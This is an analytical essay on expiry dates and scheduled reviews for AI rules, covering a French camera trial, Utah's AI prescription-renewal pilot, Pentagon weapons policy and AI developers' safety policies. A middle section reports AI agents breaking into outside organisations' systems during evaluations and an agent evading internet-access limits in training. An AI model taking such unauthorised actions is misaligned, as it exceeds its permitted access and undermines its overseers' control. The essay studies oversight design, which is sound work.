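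Parliament tried again with its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, to which the trial was easy to link. In committee on 10 December 2025, the member in charge of the bill argued that the first trial had been too short, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. The new trial would end before the 2030 Games, but the member thought its length appropriate because an experiment should not drag on and Parliament had to evaluate it. Opponents argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) that private companies wrote and ran the algorithms without any real public control, and that some towns were already using such software illegally. The evaluation committee had confirmed the illegal use and urged the authorities to stop it, since an expiry date does not restrain users who never had permission.

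When the French Senate adopted the *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026) in its final form on 5 February 2026, the software had been without a legal basis for more than ten months. The trial's end date became 31 December 2027.

Within five months the government sought to extend the trial by three years, to the end of 2030, through a public order bill known as RIPOST. The bill also widened the trial from events to buildings and other places open to the public that are permanently at risk. K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), in *Amendement n° CL513*, objected to both changes, and in June a committee of the lower house adopted their proposal to delete them. In July the government restored the extension with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). It argued that the purposes of the trial stayed strictly the same. The trial is still meant to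 prevent the same threats, but cameras could be used to detect them in more places.

On 14 August 2026 the Conseil constitutionnel approved almost the whole law. It struck down seven provisions, listed in La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien*, but left the camera trial in place. *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026) reports that the transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports as possible sites. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes the law as a considerable addition to police surveillance powers. In late 2026 the trial was legal again, covered more places than before and had four years left.

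### Did the extension follow the evidence?

The findings more or less supported the first attempt to extend the French trial. The trial had been too short and took place in unusual conditions, so running a better one was sensible. The wider scope also had some support, because a busy station in an ordinary month is a much fairer test than an Olympic venue full of police.

The 2026 extension to 2030 is harder to defend. Parliament passed it about 18 months before the trial was due to end, so it didn't have to decide yet. The main evidence was still the January 2025 report, and there can't have been much to add, because the software had been unlawful for most of the time since. If Parliament had waited until the autumn of 2027, it could have looked at a year or more of results from the renewed trial.

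A committee deleted the extension, but the deletion lasted only about two weeks. The trial also lapsed for most of a year because of a rule about amendments, an accident like the one that ended the roving wiretaps in 2020.

The steps also add up to a large change, though each looks small next to the one before. Parliament first approved the software for 22 months at major events, and has now approved it in stations and other public places until the end of 2030. By then, some people will have been walking through the Gare du Nord under the cameras for years, and ending the trial will feel like taking something away from the police.

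### Utah's law and its AI office

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due for repeal on 1 May 2025. One year was too short to learn much about how the law worked. The office it created opened in July 2024, according to GovTech, so legislators had well under a year of experience to judge when they met in early 2025. They moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

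The office can grant companies temporary relief from state rules through what Utah calls a regulatory mitigation agreement. The relief can include lower fines or a chance to correct a breach before any penalty. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes the first two agreements. One was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and the other was with Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions.

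The third has attracted far more attention. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) introduced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The department called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in such medical decisions. The system, made by Doctronic, can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* adds that the pilot excludes controlled substances and that the system is designed to pass worrying cases to a clinician.

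### What the Doctronic agreement requires

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lasts 12 months from the day the parties sign it. Either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time before then, for any reason, which allows a quick response if something suddenly goes wrong.

Doctronic has to report every month how many renewals its system approved and refused, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also send a random sample of cases and report complaints and any harm it learns about. The doctors' checks have three phases. A doctor was to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could handle that class with less supervision. Patients keep their right to sue.

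These arrangements are better than most that Congress or state legislatures have made for themselves, but they have two weak points. The first is that the final report is due up to 30 days after the agreement ends. If the office wants to renew without a gap, it has to decide before it receives the only document that covers the whole year. The monthly reports reduce this problem, but making the final report due two months before the agreement ends would remove it.

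The other weak point is the end date, which anyone who wants to object to a renewal needs to know. The 12 months run from signing. Drug Topics (2026) puts the signing in late 2025, and The AI Institute for Gastroenterology says the pilot began in October 2025, but the state didn't announce it until January 2026. The permission could therefore have run out as early as October 2026 or as late as the end of the year.

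### What a 99 per cent agreement rate means

When the pilot was announced, Doctronic said that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). The claim predates any results from the pilot and would be easy to misread if the pilot produced the same number.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a prescription renewal and a careful doctor would refuse 20 of them, perhaps because of a dangerous combination of drugs. A program that approved everybody would agree with the doctor 98 per cent of the time. A better program that agreed 99 per cent of the time would still disagree with the doctor in ten cases. If all ten were approvals that the doctor would have refused, the program would have missed half of the patients who needed a refusal.

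Reporting approvals and refusals separately, as the agreement requires, doesn't fully solve this. In the example, the doctor agrees with 980 of the program's 990 approvals, or 99 per cent, and with all ten of its refusals. Both rates look excellent, but the program refused only half of the 20 requests the doctor would have refused. That share is more useful than either rate, and the office could work it out from the monthly numbers as long as doctors review enough of the approved requests. The size of that sample therefore matters more than the headline agreement rate.

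Twelve months may also be too short to see slower harms. A patient who renews a blood pressure drug through an app every 90 days might stop seeing a doctor and miss the blood tests that would have shown a failing kidney. No single renewal would look wrong, and the damage might appear only after the pilot ended.

### The medical board objects

Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state on 20 April 2026 urging it to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state replied the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, thanks the members for their expertise and answers their concerns about the agreement.

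The board's position invites some suspicion because most of its members are in the profession whose work the system would take over. Licensed occupations have long protected their work from competition, as Hawaii's auditor found with the barbers. But the board's doctors also know things about renewing prescriptions that an AI office doesn't, and a large majority of them asked the state to stop the pilot when it was only about three and a half months old.

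On 6 May, about two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the system should be able to see a patient's medical record. It set out the advantages of access, then compared them with how much information US clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair comparison if the aim is to match ordinary care, since a doctor in a hurry may also renew without opening the record. It is less reassuring if ordinary care misses the same slow harms, because a system that handles far more renewals would repeat the same mistake far more often.

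The board, an outside body, objected, and the office published an answer and then an analysis, all within about two weeks and before the review date. The board can only advise, while the office that recruited Doctronic decides whether the pilot continues. That office has reasons to want its best-known pilot to succeed, much as a president has reasons to renew an emergency he declared. But if the state had given the board a veto over renewal, the pilot would probably have had no chance of continuing, whatever the results. A panel that included some doctors and had no stake in either side would be a better judge than the board or the office.

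Refusing to extend the pilot would be easy for now, because every patient in it already has a prescription from a licensed clinician and most could go back to getting renewals the old way. It will get harder as more patients rely on the system and clinics assign fewer staff to renewals.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued on 21 November 2012, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covered weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once activated. With some exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, senior officials had to approve these weapons before development and again before military use.

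The directive gave the department five years to reissue it, cancel it or certify that it was still current. Otherwise it would expire on 21 November 2022, ten years after it took effect. The department amended the text in May 2017, within the five-year limit, and published a new version on 25 January 2023.

The deadline seems to have prompted the new version. Officials said in 2022 that department rules called for an update after about ten years, and work was under way before the deadline. They also wanted to reflect a decade of change in technology and in the department's organization. But the deadline was not strict, since the new version came out 65 days after the original expiry date.

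Nothing visible happened in those nine weeks. The department treated the 2012 directive as still in force, and the 2023 text states that it reissues and cancels that directive, which would make little sense if it had already expired. The 2017 amendment may have counted as certifying the directive as current, in which case it never lapsed. The directive is also an order the department gives itself, so no court or company was waiting to find out whether it was still valid, whereas phone companies were when Section 702 expired.

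An actual lapse in the directive would have been worrying, because US law did not otherwise ban such weapons. A military service could have developed one without the two special approvals, although the ordinary legal review of new weapons would still have applied. Safeguards with expiry dates usually carry this danger, and the Pentagon avoided it mainly by ignoring the date. A review clause would have suited the directive better than an expiry date.

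The new version kept the standard of human judgement and the two approvals. It added a working group to support the officials who review proposals, tied the policy to the ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in 2020, and updated the list of people who must approve a weapon. It also exempted from the special approvals some supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Most of these changes were routine, and the policy's answer to the central question of how much human judgement is "appropriate" had not changed since 2012, although the technology had changed a great deal. The wording may have lasted because it was vague enough to fit almost any technology.

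### Duties to review without an expiry date

The more common arrangement for government AI rules is a duty to review them while they stay in force.

| Rule | What must be reviewed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112 (as adopted in 2024) | The lists of banned and high-risk uses | Every year |
| | The system of supervision and parts of the lists | By August 2028, then every four years |
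| | The whole act | By August 2029, then every four years |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The directive itself | Every six months at first; every two years since 2023 |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Each high-impact use of AI by a federal agency | "Periodic", with no set interval |

The European Commission has to send its findings to the European Parliament and the member states. Its first big deadline is in 2028, so only the yearly check of the two lists can catch a problem sooner. If the Commission finds that a harmful use is missing from the list of bans, it can propose a change, but the use stays legal until the EU passes one.

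Canada has a longer record of reviews but has been less punctual. Its directive covers federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. It took effect in April 2019, and the government promised to review it every six months. Eight reviews were due by April 2023, but the government was then finishing only its third, which it used to change the interval to two years. The next review ended with a new version in June 2025, 26 months later and close to the new schedule. Like Idaho, Canada replaced an unworkable timetable with one it could keep. The completed reviews led to changes in the directive, so the delays seem to have come more from an unrealistic interval than from a lack of interest.

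The US memorandum of April 2025 covers AI that is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements unless they had a waiver, so for that first year the memorandum worked much like a sunset clause.

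After that first year, the pressure is weaker. The 2024 memorandum called for a human review at least once a year and after any significant change to the system, while the 2025 version that replaced it calls for "periodic" review, where feasible. Some flexibility is useful, because a system that sorts letters doesn't need the same attention as one that flags people for investigation. But without a deadline it is hard to say an agency is late, and many agencies fell behind on their Section 610 reviews even though those had deadlines.

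## Calendars and triggers in AI developers' safety policies

The companies that build the most capable AI models set safety rules for themselves. A developer may reassess a model because a scheduled date has arrived, because tests suggest the model has reached a certain level of capability, or because something has gone wrong. A capability threshold is based on what a model could do, so it can trigger a review before the model has harmed anyone.

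### What the developers promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on dates more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does.

| | By date | By threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months; an outside check of its procedures about once a year | A risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier |
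| OpenAI | A yearly review of its framework, under Californian law | Safeguards before release at "High" capability, and during development too at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | A yearly review of its framework, under Californian law | Tests that should give a warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level" |

Anthropic's commitments come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. In each Risk Report, Anthropic covers all publicly available models and the riskiest ones that staff use internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also review the decisions it has made since the last report to use risky models internally, and say whether they still seem reasonable.

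The 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, so a slow judgement also delays the analysis. The three-to-six-month deadline doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But the Risk Report requirement is still only a review clause, because the policy lets Anthropic keep using its models if a report is late.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few dangerous capabilities, including those that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements, though OpenAI (2026) says the older document "remains the foundation". Those requirements include California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers, including Anthropic, to review their frameworks every year. The review covers the framework's rules, so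 a developer can complete it without retesting any model.

### What happened to the three-month interval

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) or after three months of improvements to an already trained model. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months. The shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that its latest evaluations finished three days late, and says the extra days improved them.

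This reason is believable, since a review that catches twice as many problems can easily be worth a longer wait, and Canada also lengthened an interval that its officials couldn't keep to. But Anthropic itself judged that the missed deadline had done no harm, and then doubled the time it allowed itself.

The other two developers tied their early tests mainly to computing power. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document" and planned to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major breakthrough. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, it promised only to test its strongest models regularly. It is hard to tell when a developer that makes such a promise is late, as it is with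 the "periodic" reviews of AI in US agencies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, brought back a calendar deadline through its Risk Reports. It also dropped the earlier promise to hold back a model until its safeguards were adequate, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures and its own need to catch up.

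### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Each signatory must assess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. It must also update its risk report on each of its most capable models in the European market at least every six months.

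The developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. Skipping updates saves work but could miss a slow harm, since people may come to rely much more heavily on an unchanged model. The developer must update the report early if it has reason to doubt that the risks are still acceptable, but this requires somebody to notice the problem first.

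These reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, generally within five working days of completion. The public sees at most a summary, so outsiders can't easily check whether a developer met its deadlines.

A late report does not take a model off the market. It does weaken the developer's claim to be complying with the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. US agencies face nothing like that under Section 610, but the Commission still has to decide to act. (The reviews under Article 112 of the AI Act concern the law itself, not particular models.)

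### The scheduled reports and the summer's incidents

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August, close to the six-month limit. The next is due by February 2027.

Anthropic also sets itself dated safety goals in a public "roadmap". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. By its own grading, Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

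The most disruptive reassessments of 2026 were unscheduled. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models got unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during outside evaluations, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026).

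| Announced in 2026 | What prompted it | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Tests of Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | The July incident and the Astra tests | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 31 August | Incidents during outside evaluations | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
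| Late September | An agent got around limits on its internet access during training | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. Press reports disagree about the reason for the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that evaded the internet limits, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

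The Astra tests show that a threshold can work faster than a six-monthly report. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company ran the tests over a few days, reached its conclusion at night and announced it the next day. But the tests came after the July break-in, so they couldn't have prevented it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and the test results as separate reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, so the August changes were a response to both a harm and a threshold.

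The public record doesn't show that a scheduled review found the problem first. Anthropic's incidents began in April, two months after its first Risk Report, and it disclosed the first of them on 30 July. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on isolating and monitoring models during training and evaluation, but the incidents were already public by then. If Anthropic had used the shortest interval in its three-to-six-month range, a report would have been due in late May, after the first incident and two months before the disclosure.

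Nobody can say whether a May report would have found the problem. Risk Reports deal with catastrophic risks, and their writers could easily overlook a much smaller fault like a badly configured test. A scheduled inspection of the test systems would have had a better chance of finding it. An internal review or a confidential report to the AI Office may also have raised the problem but not been made public.

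### A threshold that is hard to measure

The threshold for automated research has caused the most trouble in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and this is both plausibly due to AI doing the research and likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that "double" refers to the progress of AI models, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI but stays constant with it, AI has doubled the pace, but the threshold is not crossed.

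The July change has a sensible purpose, because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect self-reinforcing progress. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but its wording affects when Anthropic must commission an outside review. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must commission one when the public Risk Report omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Otherwise the review is optional, unless the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one. Anthropic's judgement therefore largely determines whether an outsider has to check it.

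Anthropic invited an outside check before its policy required one. It gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff for an 11-week investigation. METR published its findings on 5 November, including its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

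The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes the threshold of 2, so honest researchers could disagree about whether the same measurements show that it had been met. METR also thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, which makes it harder to dismiss the estimate as merely the effect of more computing power.

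Outsiders could not have made this estimate, because it depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. They can't fully check it either. The nonprofit METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

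Two weeks later, Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report. If so, that was just over four months after the date of the models that METR had doubts about.

### Are dates any harder to change?

The developers' best argument for thresholds is that thresholds direct effort to where the risk is. A model that has barely changed in six months may not need another full assessment, while a much stronger one may need an assessment before the next scheduled date. Anthropic's experience in 2024 also supports thresholds, since frequent deadlines took time away from better tests.

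Critics reply that developers can move a threshold as they approach it. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that under the new framework the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the new structure as more sensible but raises concerns about the thresholds, especially for cyber. Sixteen months later, OpenAI could not rule out the highest level in the cyber category.

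A developer can also change what a threshold requires. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, so they made little difference to the risks that the standard was designed for. That may be true, but the timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic put ASL-3 protections into effect for some of its models that same month.

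Developers can change dates as easily as they can change thresholds, and Anthropic changed dates in 2024. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. A new interval in the same kind of document is no more binding than a new threshold. The advantage of a date is that anyone can see when a developer misses it. Anthropic could say exactly how late its 2024 evaluations were, whereas in November 2026 experts were still arguing about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold.

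Anthropic has moved partly towards this view. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy put Risk Reports on a schedule.

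Faster progress is also a reason to shorten that schedule. If METR is right that capability now grows about twice as fast, and risk builds up in step with it, the best interval under the earlier formula falls by a factor of √2. A developer for whom six months was ideal in 2024 should then report about every 4.2 months. Anthropic's range allows this, but its first two reports were about six months apart.

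On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Training will start in January unless Anthropic extends the delay, which Amodei said it would do if safety progress was unsatisfactory by then.

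## How to set an expiry date for decisions handed to AI

Anthropic will decide for itself whether to extend its delay in January. A public body that hands decisions to an AI system can settle in advance who will decide on renewal, when, and on what evidence.

In an invented example, a state benefits office receives 22,500 new disability claims a year. It has 90 caseworkers, who each decide 250 claims. The office wants an AI system to decide 20,000 of the claims and would keep ten caseworkers for the other 2,500. Its permission could look like this:

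| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | The system may approve or deny new claims. It may not stop a benefit that someone already receives. Caseworkers decide a random one claim in nine without seeing the system's output. |
| Fixed baseline | In the year before the system started, 5 per cent of claims ended in a wrongful denial. The office keeps the files behind this figure. |
| Term | Two years, or 50,000 decisions by the system if that comes sooner. |
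| Evaluator | The state auditor appoints a panel with no ties to the office, the supplier or the caseworkers. |
| Evidence | The panel publishes its report by month 20. A legislative committee votes by month 22. |
| Default | Unless the committee votes to renew it, the permission ends. |
| Transition | For up to nine months after that, the system may approve claims but not deny them. |
| Changes | The permission covers one version of the system. A version that decides more than 1 per cent of test claims differently needs a new permission. |
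| Emergency trigger | If the share of claims that the system denies in a week rises ten points above normal, it stops denying claims the same day. |

A wrongful denial here is a claim that the office refused but the panel would have approved from the same file. The committee decides on renewal because the office saves money by keeping the system and is therefore a poor judge. The panel reports four months before the permission ends, whereas the final report in Utah's Doctronic pilot may arrive after the permission there has ended.

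The emergency trigger deals with sudden harm. The system decides about 385 claims a week. If it normally denies 40 per cent of them, the weekly denial rate will typically vary by about 2.5 points by chance, so a jump of ten points almost certainly means something has changed. A rise of two points a year would never set off this trigger, which is why the permission also needs an end date.

### Choosing the term

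The earlier formula, T = √(2c/g), gives the best term from the cost of a review, c, and the yearly growth in harm, g. Suppose the office wants to guard against a rate of wrongful denials that rises by two percentage points a year. On 20,000 claims, that means 400 more wrongful denials each year than the year before. If each costs $2,000 in lost income and appeals, g is $800,000. If a review costs $1.6 million, the best term is two years.

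The office can't know the growth rate in advance, so it should plan for the fastest slow rise it considers plausible. If wrongful denials rise by only one point a year, the ideal term would be 2.8 years, but keeping the two-year term would raise the total cost by only about 6 per cent.

### How many claims to check

The panel takes one random sample of the system's decisions and another of the caseworkers' decisions, both from months 7 to 18. It decides each sampled claim again without knowing whether the system or a caseworker decided it first. If the system's rate of wrongful denials starts at 5 per cent and rises steadily by two percentage points a year, it will average 7 per cent over those 12 months.

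Suppose the office wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 7 per cent, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two proportions then gives:

claims in each sample = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,210

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the chance of detecting a real rise. The next bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent would require nearly four times as many claims.

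The caseworkers decide 2,500 claims in those 12 months, just enough for their sample. At $300 a file, checking both samples costs about $1.33 million, which leaves about $270,000 of the review budget for investigating causes and holding a hearing. A much cheaper review would be close to useless, because with 200 claims in each sample the panel would have only about a 13 per cent chance of detecting the rise.

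Comparing the system with caseworkers helps to explain a change in its rate. If the system's rate has risen to 7 per cent and the caseworkers' rate is still 5, the system is probably at fault. If both have reached 7 per cent, the claims may have become harder to judge, but the caseworkers may also have lost skill. Only the fixed baseline shows that both have got worse. The panel's standards could shift too, so the panel should mix some old baseline files with the new ones and check whether it still reaches the same conclusions about the old files.

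Even a sample of this size can miss harm to a small group. If a tenth of claimants have a mental illness, each sample will contain only about 221 of them, too few to detect a rise in that group's error rate from 5 to 7 per cent. The panel also sees only submitted claims. If a confusing online form puts people off applying, the error rate may look fine while fewer people get help, so the panel should also compare the number of applications with that of the baseline year.

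### Why people keep approving

Good evidence is wasted if people are used to saying yes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's AI writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and users can have it ask before it acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and described "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

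An experiment described in the August post is better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate alone, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

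The company published its own figures while making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the fall over a session is what we would expect if frequent requests wear people out.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may look harder at plans than at commands because plans come up less often and matter more, although they may also reject plans because they want something different. A renewal every two years is more like approving a plan than approving a command, which is some reason to hope that people will look hard at renewals too.

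Companies have long used a closer equivalent to renewal, the access review, in which managers periodically check which employees may use which computer systems. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study in which reviewers revoked only 1.2 per cent of permissions. Ten experts interviewed for the paper estimated that 22.8 per cent of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. The two figures come from different sources, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many reviewers approve permissions with little scrutiny.

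Baumer and colleagues also tested whether a different default would help. They asked 102 people at a university to review 160 permissions, half of which were excessive. When the software preselected "reject", participants revoked an average of 77 permissions, compared with 68 when it preselected nothing. But their decisions were no more accurate. An expiry date, which makes lapse the default, may likewise increase refusals without improving decisions.

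Nearly all the participants did improve the permissions overall, so reviews can work when people have clear information and enough time. Real reviewers also face a pressure that the experiment left out. If a manager wrongly removes someone's access, the employee complains at once and everyone knows who is to blame, whereas a wrongly approved permission may go unnoticed for years. The benefits committee faces a similar pressure to renew, because refusing would cause a visible backlog, while people who wrongly lose a claim are scattered and may never learn why.

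The state auditor can use the dangerous-command experiment to check the panel. For example, the auditor could hide 100 files with known wrongful denials among the panel's files and count how many the panel finds. If it finds only 70, its figures probably understate the true rate of wrongful denials, and the committee should know that before it votes. The panel can avoid a rush at the end by starting to read files in month 7.

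### When the system changes before the date

The supplier may replace the AI model within the two years. The panel would then be evaluating a system that no longer exists, and its findings might not apply to the new one.

Ending the permission after every update would discourage useful repairs. The office can instead run each new version on 2,000 stored claims that the supplier has never seen and compare its decisions with the approved version's. If more than 20 decisions differ, the new version needs its own permission. The office should count changed decisions rather than total denials, because a new version could wrongly deny 50 people and approve 50 others without changing the total.

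The approved version is another fixed baseline. Without it, ten updates that each change 0.5 per cent of decisions could all pass, even though together they could change up to 5 per cent.

A better version will also fail this test if it corrects many mistakes. The panel can then review only the decisions that changed. If 100 of the 2,000 differ, the review costs $30,000 at $300 a file. The committee can decide within weeks while the office continues to use the approved version. The contract therefore has to require the supplier to keep that version available for the whole term.

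Some changes should end the permission whatever the test finds. If the supplier starts to use a new kind of personal data, such as claimants' social media posts, the committee should consider whether that is acceptable, even if every decision stays the same. A change in who owns or runs the system should also require a new decision.

### When use changes faster than the calendar

People can change how they use an AI system even when the software stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The longest stretches that Claude worked without stopping nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests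 that better models weren't the only cause.

People can give an AI more independence without reducing oversight. Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. The data are again self-reported and cover one company's product, which people mainly use to write software, so caseworkers might behave differently.

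AI use also spreads quickly to new places. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A yearly review could easily come after most of such a change had happened.

Shorter terms are one answer, but they would tire reviewers again. The example limits both the time and the number of decisions. At the expected rate, the system will make 40,000 decisions in two years. If claims surge or the office gives the system more of them, the term will end early, at 50,000 decisions.

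The panel can also publish interim figures every three months. A quarter of its sample, about 550 claims from each group, can reliably detect only a rise from 5 per cent to a little over 9. This is too crude to detect slow harm, but it would catch a fast rise well before month 20. More frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely, so a worrying interim figure should lead to a closer look and not automatically end the permission.

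### Keeping people who can take over

The committee can refuse renewal only if somebody else can decide the claims. If the office dismisses all 90 caseworkers, the committee will have little choice but to renew in month 22, even if the evidence is bad, because, like Parliament with British military law, it could not accept a lapse.

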